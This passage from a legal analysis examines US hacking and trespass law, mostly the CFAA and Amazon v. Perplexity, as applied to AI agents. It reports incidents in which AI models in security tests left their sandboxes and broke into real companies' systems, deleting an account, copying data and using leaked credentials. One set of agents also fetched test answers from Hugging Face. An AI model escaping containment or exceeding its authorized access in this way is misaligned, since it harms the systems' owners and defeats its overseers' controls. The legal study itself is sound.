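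The companies that Claude broke into had not invited it in. One had a name that matched a fictional target, but a matching name does not amount to consent. The security firms that ran Mythos 5's malicious package are a closer case, because they chose to install unknown software in order to inspect it. That might count as consent to the package running on their scanners, but it would be very hard to argue that it also covered using leaked credentials on a live database.

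Whether a mistake about permission excuses someone depends heavily on who caused it. If a tester's employer tells him that a network is a simulation, his belief may defeat a criminal charge that requires knowledge. But it is no defence to a trespass claim from the network's owner, who never spoke to him. If the owner had given him the same assurance, the tester would probably have a defence to both.

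A person who was misled about permission may be able to recover what they had to pay from whoever misled them. In *Adamson v Jarvis* (1827), an English auctioneer sold goods for a client who turned out not to own them. He had to compensate the true owner, and then recovered the money from the client whose instructions he had followed. Such a claim protects the misled person only if the other party can pay and the law allows the suit.

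### Trespass to a computer

A computer is movable property, which lawyers call a chattel. To establish trespass to a chattel, the owner generally has to show harm, for example that the intruder damaged the object, reduced its value or deprived the owner of its use for a substantial time. A landowner does not have to show harm, so walking across a field is a trespass even if it leaves no mark.

The California Supreme Court applied this requirement to computers in *Intel Corp. v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six mass emails criticising the company over nearly two years, to as many as 35,000 employees at a time. Intel told him to stop and tried to block the emails, but he got around the blocks. Nobody could have thought that Intel consented. But the court ruled against Intel by four votes to three, because the emails had neither damaged nor slowed its computers,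 and the time employees lost reading them was not an injury to the machines.

So civil law is strict about mistakes and, in computer cases, fairly demanding about harm. An intruder who crashed a server would be liable under this tort even if he honestly thought he had permission, while a malicious one who only looked around might not be. In the Claude Opus 4.7 run, deleting a user's account is the sort of harm the California court had in mind, and so is making a server unresponsive, if the attack caused that. Copying chat histories left the originals in place, so the company would probably have to rely on some other claim for that.

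### The Iowa courthouse

The arrest of two security testers in an Iowa courthouse shows how hard it can be to classify a single mistake. Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn worked for the security firm Coalfire and carried a letter of authorization from the state's judicial branch.

The paperwork was less clear than either side later suggested. In their own account for the court, *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment*, DeMercurio and Wynn (2026) point out that the contract allowed lockpicking and work between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m., and barred them from warning local police. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020), the contract also banned forcing doors open and tampering with alarms. The men found a courthouse door unlocked, shut it, and reopened it with a plastic cutting board, which the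 sheriff considered forcing the door.

A sergeant phoned one of the officials who had signed the letter. The official confirmed the job, and a deputy told the men they could go. When the sheriff arrived and asked whether they realized the building belonged to the county, DeMercurio replied, "No, sir. This is the address they gave us."

The client, the state court administration, then said that it had never asked for forced entry, although Associated Press (2019) found that the contract seemed to include plans for break-ins. A law firm that the court officials hired to investigate found ambiguous contract language and no ill intent on either side. Associated Press (2019) reported in October that the firm also concluded that the judicial branch seemed to control security in its own parts of county courthouses, such as courtrooms and judges' chambers. It was unclear whether its authority extended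 to the rest of the building.

The testers may have been mistaken about what their contract covered, who owned the building, or what powers a state court has inside a county's property. The last would be a mistake about civil law rather than criminal law, as the tenant's was about his floorboards. Iowa's criminal code allows evidence of a mistake of fact or law if it tends to disprove an element of the crime.

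The first charges, third-degree burglary and possession of burglary tools, had a more basic weakness, because burglary in Iowa requires intent to commit a felony, an assault or a theft inside, and these men had entered to prepare a security report. In October 2019 the county attorney reduced the charges to trespass, where permission mattered more, and on 30 January 2020 he dismissed them. The statement in Coalfire (2020) said that continued prosecution would not best serve "the long-term interests of justice", but did not concede that the men had been authorized.

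The testers sued the county and the sheriff in July 2021 for false arrest and defamation, among other things. Kauffman (2023), in *Lawsuit over 'authorized' courthouse burglary bounces back to state court*, reports that a federal judge, Stephen Locher, was inclined to agree that the judicial branch could control access to courthouses, but thought it unclear how far it could do so independently of officials such as the sheriff. He therefore concluded that the testers had no "clearly established" constitutional right not to be arrested, and dismissed their federal claim. The same uncertainty might have helped the testers at a criminal trial.

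The remaining claims went back to state court and ended in the $600,000 settlement, dated 21 January 2026, according to a statement from the testers' lawyer, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026). De Mercurio and Wynn say the settlement confirms that their work was authorized. But a settlement doesn't decide questions of law, and no court ever ruled on who could authorize them to enter the building.

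A trespass claim by the county against the two men would have depended entirely on that question. Their belief that they had permission would have been irrelevant, because it came from the judicial branch and the county had done nothing to encourage it. The damages would probably have been small, since the men said the doors were unharmed. The testers might have had difficulty recovering the money from their client, the judicial branch, which had written the letter and supplied the address, because Diaz says the legislature had given it immunity from suit.

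Iowa's chief justice responded by banning physical break-ins at courthouses and requiring a lawyer to review every testing contract. Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, told KrebsOnSecurity that his company had not understood which parts of the buildings belonged to the state and which to the county. He added that when a client's chief security officer gives testers a list of internet addresses to attack, they typically accept it as enough permission. He said he had begun to wonder when a lawyer should check.

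## What counts as authorization, and who has accessed a computer when an agent does it?

Congress never defined "authorization" in the CFAA, so judges have had to work out who can give permission to use a computer and how that permission ends. Permission comes from the computer's owner on every reading they have adopted. An agent's belief that it has permission does not change what the owner allowed, even if that belief comes from its prompt.

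The Act's main offence also applies only to someone who "accesses" a computer. Courts rarely had to decide who that was, because the defendant had usually been at the keyboard or written the program. In August 2026, a federal appeals court had to answer the question for an AI agent in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity.

### Permission that an owner gives and takes back

Christopher Brekka worked for LVRC Holdings, which ran an addiction treatment centre in Nevada. While he was discussing buying a share of the business, he emailed company documents to his own and his wife's personal accounts. The talks failed, he left, and LVRC sued him under the CFAA. It argued that an employee loses his authorization as soon as he uses the computer against his employer's interests, a theory another federal appeals court had accepted in 2006.

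The Ninth Circuit rejected that theory in *LVRC Holdings v. Brekka* (2009). LVRC had given Brekka permission to use its computer and had not withdrawn it, so he was authorized whatever he was planning. Under the court's definition, a person acts without authorization if he never had permission to use the computer for any purpose, or if he keeps using it after the employer has withdrawn permission. LVRC also accused Brekka of logging in after he left the company. That would have been unauthorized, but LVRC could not prove that he was the one who did it.

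Authorization therefore depended on what LVRC had done, not on what Brekka was thinking. The case involved a bad motive, but the court's reasoning should also apply to an honest mistake. If an employee keeps his company's permission even while planning to betray the company, a stranger does not gain permission by honestly believing he has it. An agent that breaks into a real server, thinking it is a practice target, falls into the court's first category, because the owner never let the agent's operators use the machine for any purpose.

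*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) concerned a company that had its users' permission to use their Facebook accounts, but not Facebook's. Power ran a website that gathered a person's social media accounts in one place. In December 2008 it offered $100 to the first 100 people who each brought in 100 new friends, and it spread the offer through users' Facebook accounts with their consent. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power switched addresses and continued.

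The Ninth Circuit thought Power could reasonably have taken its users' consent as permission until Facebook's cease-and-desist letter arrived, but after that it needed Facebook's permission as well. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. Once the bank has thrown him out and banned him, he can't go back in on the friend's permission alone.

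A mistake about who can give permission may therefore create little liability under the CFAA until the owner objects. But the court did not treat every obstacle as an objection. Getting around an IP address block does not by itself make access unauthorized, because a blocked user may not notice the block, or may blame it on something a roommate did on the same connection. An agent could misread a refused connection in much the same way.

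A plain statement is harder to misread. A banner saying that access is not permitted, like the one in Anthropic's replays, would have much the same effect as Facebook's letter if a human intruder read it. If only an agent read it, a court would first have to decide whether the agent's operator had received the message.

### Open and closed gates

The Supreme Court interpreted the Act's other phrase, "exceeds authorized access", in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a law enforcement database. His login gave him access to the database, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court held by six votes to three that he had not violated the CFAA.

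Under the Supreme Court's test in *Van Buren*, authorization depends on whether the gates are "up or down", meaning whether the person can enter a computer, or a particular part of it. Van Buren could enter the database, so his reason did not matter. The Court worried that the government's reading would make criminals of ordinary people, such as employees who check the news on a work computer against company policy. According to the American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, an employer that wants to keep a user out of an area must close a gate to it. But the Court left open whether a contract or policy can be a gate, or only a technical barrier.

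That gap matters when an agent mistakes the scope of its authorization. Suppose a hospital gives a contractor's agent a login that opens both its appointment records and its payroll, but the contract covers only appointments. If the agent misreads the contract and opens the payroll, the gate would be open under a purely technical test but closed under one that counts contracts. If the payroll has its own password and the agent guesses it, the gate is closed under either test. If the agent stays within the appointment records but uses them for something the hospital has forbidden, *Van Buren* protects the contractor from a CFAA claim, though not from a claim for breach of contract.

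In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit reasoned that the words "without authorization" probably do not apply to pages that anyone can read without logging in, even after the owner has objected. hiQ Labs collected public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. When LinkedIn told it to stop, hiQ sought a court order to keep its access, and the Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary order in its favour.

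hiQ still lost in the end. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement through its scraping and its use of fake profiles. The case closed with a judgment, agreed between the parties, for $500,000 and a permanent ban. An agent that wrongly thinks it may copy public pages is thus unlikely to involve anyone in a CFAA violation, but its operator may have to pay under some other law.

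These rulings would probably treat two of Claude Mythos 5's actions differently, although the model thought it was in a simulation both times. PyPI lets anyone open an account and upload software, so the model's upload may have been authorized even though the package was malicious. (The Act has a separate offence of transmitting harmful code.) But when the model used leaked credentials to enter a security company's live database, it bypassed a restriction on access.

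### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional agent called the Assistant that can shop for the user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity let the Assistant shop there anyway and declined to send a "user-agent string", a label that would have let Amazon recognise the agent and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and California's hacking statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA).

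On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order a court can make before trial if the claimant looks likely to win. She found that the Assistant entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Under *Power Ventures*, the customers' permission was not enough once Amazon had refused. No court had previously applied that rule to AI agents, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it a week later (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

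A three-judge panel vacated the injunction on 4 August. In his opinion, Judge Milan Smith considered whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all. He did not address whether Amazon's refusal made the access unauthorized, the question that had decided the case in March.

The answer depended on how the software worked. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) traces the panel's technical account partly to a brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and several others. The Comet browser runs on the customer's own computer. When the customer asks for a product, the browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The browser then makes the next request to Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

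The panel also relied on two points about the statute's wording. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and that word means a person, which in federal criminal law includes a company. The Assistant, "however advanced", was a tool. Under *Van Buren*, access means entering a computer system or part of one. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves amount to entering Amazon's servers, so it was the customer who entered them, with the Assistant's help.

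Amazon had argued that Perplexity's instructions made the Assistant's actions Perplexity's own. The argument has some force because the customer might not choose any of the Assistant's clicks. A locksmith who guides a customer by video call as she opens her own door has not entered her house, but it is less clear that he has stayed outside if he steers a robot through the door. The panel recognised this difficulty and declined to decide whether Perplexity might, on other facts, control the Assistant closely enough to be accessing the computer itself.

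The panel also had to address *Power Ventures*, where the same court had held a company liable for acting through its users' accounts. The panel said the earlier judges had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had focused their analysis on authorization. The rule about an owner's refusal therefore still applies, but only after a claimant shows that the defendant accessed the computer.

The panel supported its reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applied even though Amazon was suing for a civil wrong, because the same words define the crime. The judges reasoned that if Perplexity were accessing Amazon illegally, a customer who asked for its help might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding the offence, which Congress was unlikely to have wanted.

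If the customer is the one accessing the computer, however, she is also the obvious defendant if Amazon wants to sue for unauthorized access, as Techdirt points out. She has a stronger defense than Perplexity would have had, since Amazon gave her an account and *Van Buren* makes it doubtful that breaking a website's rules is a federal crime. But the panel did not decide whether her access was authorized. It said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, so she may face a contract claim or lose her account.

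The California claim also failed, even though that statute defines access more broadly. The panel reasoned that the focus is "still on the person accessing or causing the access" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). McCarthy, who had called the March decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents, welcomed the result but noted that Perplexity still faces other legal issues.

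The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Their ruling does not cover tort claims, such as trespass or negligence, and applies only to the technology described in the court papers. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) adds that the judges did not decide whether Amazon had proved the $5,000 loss that its claim requires. They were reviewing a temporary order, so they decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the existing evidence.

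Amazon asked the court on 18 August to rehear the case. The court refused on 10 September, leaving the panel's decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the district court, where Amazon could try to show that Perplexity controls the Assistant more closely than the panel understood.

### Whose errand is the agent running?

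The panel's test depends heavily on which machine contacts the website. Many agents, including OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, run on computers their provider operates. If a customer asked such an agent to buy the same item from Amazon, the provider's machine would connect to the site. Although the request and the purchase would be identical, the provider might now be the one accessing Amazon's computers. If so, it would need Amazon's permission under *Power Ventures*.

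In *Norms of Computer Trespass*, CFAA scholar Orin Kerr (2016) proposes a test that does not depend on where the software runs. He argues that access is unauthorized when the owner requires authentication, such as a password, and the person entering is neither the authenticated user nor that user's agent, in the ordinary legal sense of someone who acts for another. An account holder can therefore send a helper, but the helper's rights cover only what the account holder has asked for.

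Under Kerr's test, a company that logs in to a customer's account to buy her a kettle has authorization, but not if it stays logged in to copy her order history for its own marketing. Using a stolen password is also unauthorized under the test, because knowing a password does not make someone the account holder's agent. The Hugging Face users whose credentials OpenAI's agents picked up had not asked anyone to act for them.

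Kerr's test is less clear when the agent makes an honest mistake about its task. If a customer asks a company's software to buy a kettle and it also cancels her subscription, the software has exceeded its instructions without serving anyone else. A court using the test could borrow agency law's standard of reasonable understanding. That standard would allow for some mistakes about scope but not for a mistake about identity, because a customer cannot authorize an agent to enter an account that she has no right to enter herself.

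Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, builds on this to answer the question the panel left open, proposing that a provider whose agent follows its user's directions should presumptively inherit the user's authorization, wherever the agent runs. A platform could rebut the presumption by identifying a particular access that served the provider's own aims. For example, it could point to the provider using a customer's login to enter the platform for the provider's own commercial project, but not to the agent sending her page to the provider's servers to finish her purchase.

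Wu defends a presumption mainly on grounds of fair notice. People should be able to tell whether they are committing a federal crime, and a shopper generally cannot see which machine her software runs on or whether the platform has objected to it. Wu also relies on *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018). Rimini, a support company, used automated tools to download Oracle's files for customers entitled to them, although Oracle's terms prohibited that method. The Ninth Circuit held that this did not violate the CDAFA, because the taking itself was generally permitted.

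One objection is that the errand depends on an instruction the platform never sees. Wu replies that the platform can examine the requests reaching its own servers and obtain the rest during a lawsuit. That may work for Amazon, whose engineers built a digital fingerprint to identify Comet. A small website would probably find it much harder, and would have to start an expensive lawsuit to learn whether it had a case.

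Platforms object more fundamentally that their refusal must count no matter who sent the agent. In its petition for rehearing, which MLex (2026) quotes, Amazon warned of "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" entering secure systems. It argued that website owners are entitled to guard against what such agents do and are best placed to do so. It also said the panel had refused to follow an earlier Ninth Circuit decision and had not deferred to the district court's findings of fact.

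The 2026 break-ins strengthen this argument. An owner bears the damage when an agent misjudges what it is allowed to do, and cannot check whether a customer's agent is careful. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments appear with McCarthy's post, asks why the law should not back a preference Amazon had stated so clearly. But he also expects owners to claim more power than they need, and worries that people could face serious liability for visiting a site without first researching whether they are allowed to.

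Wu points out that Amazon could close the accounts of customers who use the Assistant, and that there is no sign in the court record that it has done so. Amazon also runs an agent, "Buy for Me", which shops on other retailers' sites. If any platform could make an agent's access a federal offence by objecting to it, Amazon would risk liability for its own agent too.

Contract law and account closures are reasonable remedies when a known customer's agent is making a purchase, but they don't help companies that have no relationship with the intruder. The dispute over refusals hardly matters for those companies, though, because nobody had given the agents that broke into them an account or any other permission that the owner could withdraw.

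### A test with no outside user

Unlike Amazon's case, the 2026 security tests involved no customer between the agent's provider and the website. No court has applied the August ruling to a test of this kind, so the analysis that follows is inference.

If an agent is a tool, someone else accessed the computer, most likely whoever directed the agent. Depending on the test, that could be the developer or an outside evaluator. It doesn't have to be one identifiable employee, since the panel's definition of "whoever" includes companies. The accessor also doesn't have to choose each computer. Robert Morris, a graduate student, was convicted under the CFAA after he released a self-copying program in 1988, now called the Morris worm, that spread to machines he had never touched. As Techdirt observes, the worm was not a person either, but there was no user between Morris and the worm's actions.

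OpenAI is the simplest case because it was both developer and evaluator. It appears to be the accessor whether a court asks who gave the agents their instructions or whose task they were carrying out. OpenAI could reply that it told the agents to solve a set of exercises inside a closed environment, and that they defeated its controls to leave. The statute also requires intent, and this is a serious argument about whether OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face. But if the same argument meant that OpenAI had not accessed the computers, it would lead to the odd conclusion that nobody entered the 41 machines on which the agents ran their code.

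In the Amazon case, the customer gave the task and owned the machine, so the panel did not have to decide which mattered more. Anthropic's tests are harder because Anthropic wrote the prompt but Irregular built the environment. A court that cared most about who directed the agent would look first at Anthropic. A court that emphasized the connecting machine, which the panel also considered, would ask who operated the test computers.

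The roles differed again in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, where AISI chose the exercise and Anthropic's and OpenAI's models determined what to do next. Under the panel's reasoning, AISI resembles the customer, and the developers resemble Perplexity. A developer therefore has a fairly good argument that it accessed nothing, unless the claimant can show that the developer exercised more control than Perplexity did. AISI might also be immune from suit in an American court because it is a foreign government body.

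California's statute could apply somewhat more broadly. The provision that Amazon relied on covers a person who accesses or "causes to be accessed" a computer. The panel thought it didn't cover Perplexity because the customer had caused the access. In a test with no customer, a company that started the agent and left a route to the internet open would find it harder to argue that someone else had caused the access.

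Kerr's test and Wu's presumption would not help these companies. Both let a provider rely on the permission of an account holder who sent the agent, but no account holder at the companies Claude broke into had sent it. Claude was also carrying out the developer's own task, and in that situation Wu would treat the provider as an accessor in its own right. Techdirt also thinks the August ruling should not reassure OpenAI or Anthropic about their tests, although it expects the intent requirement to be an obstacle to any claim.

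### Why a prompt cannot supply permission

Anthropic's prompt permitted Claude to attack a practice target, and Anthropic and Irregular were entitled to give that permission. The prompt also falsely described the surrounding network as a simulation, but this was a statement of fact rather than a grant of permission. Even if Anthropic had written "you may enter any system you can reach", that would not have authorized Claude to do anything on a stranger's server, because Anthropic had no right to permit it.

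Claude's belief adds nothing to the prompt on the question of authorization. A court would have reached the same answer even if Claude Opus 4.7 had been certain that it was authorized to be in the real company's system. A sincere belief can matter to whether a defendant had the intent the Act requires, which courts decide separately.

An owner can give permission to people it has never met. Many companies publish a standing invitation to security researchers, usually listing the systems they may test and the methods they may use. If an agent strayed from an exercise into one of those systems and happened to stay within the published rules, its operator could argue that the access was authorized even though neither the operator nor the agent had read the invitation. The argument would fail as soon as the agent broke those rules, for example by copying customers' data when the company had allowed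 researchers only to report the flaw.

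## What must a defendant have known under the US hacking statutes?

A person responsible for an agent's unauthorized access to a stranger's computer is liable under the CFAA only if they had the state of mind the Act requires. For each of the offences most relevant to the 2026 break-ins, the defendant must have intended to do something, such as enter a computer or cause damage. An employee who honestly believed that a test was sealed would therefore probably have a defence to all of them. An employee who knew that the agent might get out might also have a defence, because the Act punishes recklessness about damage but not recklessness about access.

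### Which word applies to which act

The Act's words of intent apply to different parts of each offence.

| Offence | State of mind about the access or transmission | State of mind about the result |
|---|---|---|
| § 1030(a)(2), obtaining information | Intentionally accesses without authorization, or exceeds authorized access | None stated; the defendant must obtain information |
| § 1030(a)(4), fraud | Knowingly accesses without authorization, or exceeds authorized access | Intends to defraud, and obtains something of value |
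| § 1030(a)(5)(A), damage by code | Knowingly transmits a program, code or command | Intentionally causes damage without authorization |
| § 1030(a)(5)(B), reckless damage | Intentionally accesses without authorization | Recklessly causes damage |
| § 1030(a)(5)(C), damage and loss | Intentionally accesses without authorization | None stated; the defendant must cause damage and loss |

The first offence covers the most cases because an intruder who reads a single file has obtained information. A first conviction normally carries up to a year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the defendant acted for commercial advantage or private gain, or to further another crime or civil wrong, or if the information was worth more than $5,000.

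Section 1030(a)(2), unlike (a)(4), doesn't require intent to defraud. For that reason, the Tenth Circuit upheld a man's conviction in *United States v. Willis* (2007) for helping an acquaintance who committed identity theft. He had given her a login to a database of personal information that his employer subscribed to, and she used it for the thefts.

Where the Act requires intent to defraud, an honest belief can defeat a claim. In *Fidlar Technologies v. LPS Real Estate Data Solutions* (2016), a data company wrote software that downloaded county land records without incurring the print fees charged through Fidlar's own viewing program. The Seventh Circuit found too little evidence that the company meant to deceive anyone, partly because it used the same software in counties that charged no print fees. In the UK tests, Mythos 5 invented identities to get malicious code approved, which looks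 like deception, but a charge under (a)(4) would need a person who intended to defraud.

Damage by code is the only one of the five offences that does not require access. "Damage" means impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. In *QVC v. Resultly* (2015), Resultly's program for collecting product listings sent so many requests to the website of QVC, a shopping channel, that the site's servers failed. A federal court refused QVC a preliminary injunction because QVC was unlikely to prove that Resultly had intended the damage. An evaluator running a hacking exercise knows that its agent will send harmful code, but normally expects the code to damage only practice machines.

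The other two damage offences both require intentional access without authorization. For one, the prosecutor must also prove that the defendant was reckless about the damage. The other requires no state of mind about the damage, but the prosecutor must prove that the access caused loss as well as damage.

### Recklessness about damage

In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, see the reckless damage offence as a plausible basis for liability. They suggest that a company may consciously disregard a known risk if it tells a highly capable model to exploit software flaws, disables its safeguards and gives it internet access, even if that access is restricted. OpenAI's test had all these features.

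The weakness of this theory is that "recklessly" applies only to the damage. The prosecutor must first prove that the defendant intentionally accessed the computer without authorization. A company that takes chances with its agent's containment is reckless about whether the agent will reach other people's computers, but the Act has no offence of recklessly accessing a computer.

The offence works better against someone who breaks in on purpose and is careless about the consequences. Christopher Phillips, a student at the University of Texas, deliberately broke into a university website with a program that guessed social security numbers until it got in. The number of guesses crashed the university's system, though he may not have wanted that. In *United States v. Phillips* (2007), the Fifth Circuit upheld his conviction for this offence.

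Cohen and colleagues rely partly on *United States v. Morris* (1991), the appeal of the graduate student who released the Morris worm. Morris designed the worm to check whether each computer already had a copy. Administrators could have blocked it by making their computers falsely report a copy, so he programmed it to copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one. He badly underestimated how often it would check the same machine. Computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres, and a warning he sent with a friend's help arrived too late to be of much use.

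Morris argued that the prosecution had to prove he meant to cause harm. At the time, the Act punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorization and thereby caused a loss of at least $1,000. The Second Circuit held that "intentionally" applied to the access but not the harm, and upheld his conviction. He received three years' probation, community service and a fine.

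The court also pointed to evidence that Morris had designed the worm to spread to computers where he had no account. He therefore intended the access, though not the extent of the damage. In the lawyers' other example, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a carmaker likewise deliberately sent a software update to a customer's vehicle and caused damage it had not intended. But Anthropic did not intend Claude to access outside companies' systems. *Morris* would be a much closer precedent if a developer released an agent to break into whatever it could find.

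The recklessness theory could still succeed if a court treated the agent's aim as the company's intention, or if it held that telling an agent to exploit a target amounts to intending every access that follows. The second holding would read "intentionally" very broadly, since the instruction concerned a target the agent had permission to attack.

Former Justice Department lawyers quoted by Tucker disagree about how far the Act reaches. Michael Zweiback, who prosecuted cybercrime in Los Angeles, says the department has statutes it can use against a company that tests its agents recklessly, and that it would have to decide whether to make an example of one. Kiran Raj, a former senior department official, thinks it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies intended the break-ins.

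Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* argues that OpenAI's announcement seems to describe every element of a CFAA offence, but concludes that the test was not criminally reckless. It compares removing a model's guardrails to removing the brakes for a crash test, and notes that OpenAI had tried to contain the models. The article appeared in July, before it became public that OpenAI had missed warnings. Those warnings make recklessness easier to argue, but they don't show that anyone intended the agents to enter Hugging Face.

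### Does the intent have to cover the missing permission?

Suppose a human security tester mistypes one digit of an internet address and breaks into a dentist's server instead of his client's. He meant to access the machine at the address he typed, but he thought he had permission. He is guilty if "intentionally" in § 1030(a)(2) applies only to the access, but not if it also applies to "without authorization".

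The Act's wording and history both favour the tester. The word "intentionally" comes before the whole phrase "accesses a computer without authorization". Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986, and the Senate Judiciary Committee explained in its report that it wanted to punish intentional acts of unauthorized access "rather than mistaken, inadvertent, or careless ones", and that an intentional act must be the person's "conscious objective".

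Appeals courts have said similar things, though in cases that did not depend on whether the defendant honestly believed the access was permitted. In *Willis*, the Tenth Circuit described the required intent as intent to obtain unauthorized access. In *United States v. Sablan* (1996), a former bank employee entered the bank after hours and logged in with an old password. She argued that the law was unconstitutional because it punished her for damage she had not intended. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that the prosecution still had to prove that she had accessed the computer with wrongful intent.

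The Supreme Court also presumes that Congress means to require a guilty state of mind about the facts that make otherwise innocent conduct wrongful. Anthony Elonis posted violent lyrics about his estranged wife on Facebook. A jury convicted him of making threats after being told that it could do so if a reasonable person would have expected readers to take the lyrics as threats. The statute did not specify a state of mind for that element, but in *Elonis v. United States* (2015) the Court reversed the conviction because the instruction required only negligence.

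In *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), a foreign student lost his immigration status after his university dismissed him for poor grades. He then fired guns at a shooting range, which people unlawfully in the country may not do. The Supreme Court held that the government had to prove he knew he was in the country unlawfully, since possessing a gun can otherwise be innocent.

*Ruan v. United States* (2022) is the closest of these cases to a mistake about authorization. Two doctors had been convicted of prescribing opioids outside the accepted limits of medical practice. Federal law makes it a crime to distribute such drugs knowingly or intentionally, "except as authorized". The government argued that doctors should be guilty if they had not made an objectively reasonable effort to stay within the limits of medical practice. The Court disagreed, holding that once a doctor produces evidence of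 being authorized to prescribe, the prosecution must prove that the doctor knew or intended that the particular prescription was unauthorized. Jurors may still doubt that a doctor held a claimed belief if it is very unreasonable, as under the English honest-belief rule.

The same reasoning seems to protect the tester who mistyped an address. Permission separates a security test from an unlawful intrusion, much as it separates a prescription from an unlawful drug sale. The CFAA's wording also helps him more than the drug statute's wording helped the doctors, because the drug statute placed "except as authorized" outside the clause containing the words of intent. However, *Ruan* involved much heavier penalties and a vague medical standard, and a prosecutor could argue that checking who owns a server is easier than determining the limits of accepted medical practice.

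The tester has the better argument, but the Supreme Court has not applied these decisions to the CFAA. *Rehaif* also suggests that the protection extends to some mistakes of law, because the Court treated the student's immigration status as a legal question separate from the gun offence. Someone who misreads a contract as covering a particular server could argue that he made a similar mistake.

### What prosecutors have undertaken to prove

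The Justice Department's charging policy adopts the reading that favours the tester. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a prosecutor must be ready to show that the person knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorized. Because the policy refers to facts, it would not protect someone who knew about Amazon's refusal but misjudged its legal effect. The policy is also an internal instruction, so a defendant cannot enforce it in court, and it does not bind a company suing for damages.

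Since 2022, the policy has also directed prosecutors to decline cases of good-faith security research. The researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to make that type of device or service, or its users, safer. AI evaluations fit this description poorly. For example, OpenAI was measuring what its models could do, and its agents went to Hugging Face for the answers to a test. An AI company would do better to rely on the first part of the policy by arguing that its staff did not know the facts.

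President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* on 2 June 2026. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA enforcement against anyone who uses AI to "illegally access or damage a computer without authorization", including by using agents to take data for later criminal or unlawful use. Cohen and colleagues think this exposes companies to greater risk when they test agents with reduced guardrails. The risk of investigation may be greater, but access is illegal only if it meets the Act's existing requirements. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from another law firm, notes that the order does not expand the CFAA.

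The government has shown little sign of using the order against AI developers. When Senator Josh Hawley questioned FBI director Kash Patel in September, Patel said the bureau should go after people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". According to Tucker, the FBI had not publicly announced any investigation by 24 September. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department and helped develop its policy on security research, told Johnson he would not consider a CFAA charge for these hacks under the current statute.

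### Suing under § 1030(g)

A victim can sue under the Act even if no one is prosecuted. The victim must have suffered damage or loss, and the conduct must involve one of several listed harms, such as physical injury, a threat to public health or a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring systems, and revenue lost because a service was interrupted. If the $5,000 loss is the only listed harm, the victim can recover only economic damages. The victim must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage.

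Hugging Face could probably meet the threshold because, according to Above the Law, it had to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials and hire outside forensic specialists. A company that learned of an intrusion only when Anthropic contacted it might also meet the threshold if it then paid for a proper investigation.

The plaintiff's harder task would be to prove a violation of the Act itself, which § 1030(g) requires. Cohen and colleagues suggest that victims might claim damages on theories of recklessness or foreseeability. But if an agent's escape was foreseeable, the defendant company may have been negligent, and that alone does not prove that anyone intended the access. Intent is still required in a civil case, although the lower standard of proof makes it easier to establish.

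The CFAA has barred suits for "negligent design or manufacture" of hardware and software since 2001. In 1999, Toshiba agreed to a settlement worth about $2.1 billion after laptop owners sued under the CFAA over a disk controller that could corrupt data. The bar does not mention careless operation. A victim could therefore argue that its suit concerns how a company ran a test rather than how it built a model, but it would still need to prove the intentional access or other violation its claim depends on.

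### California's "knowingly"

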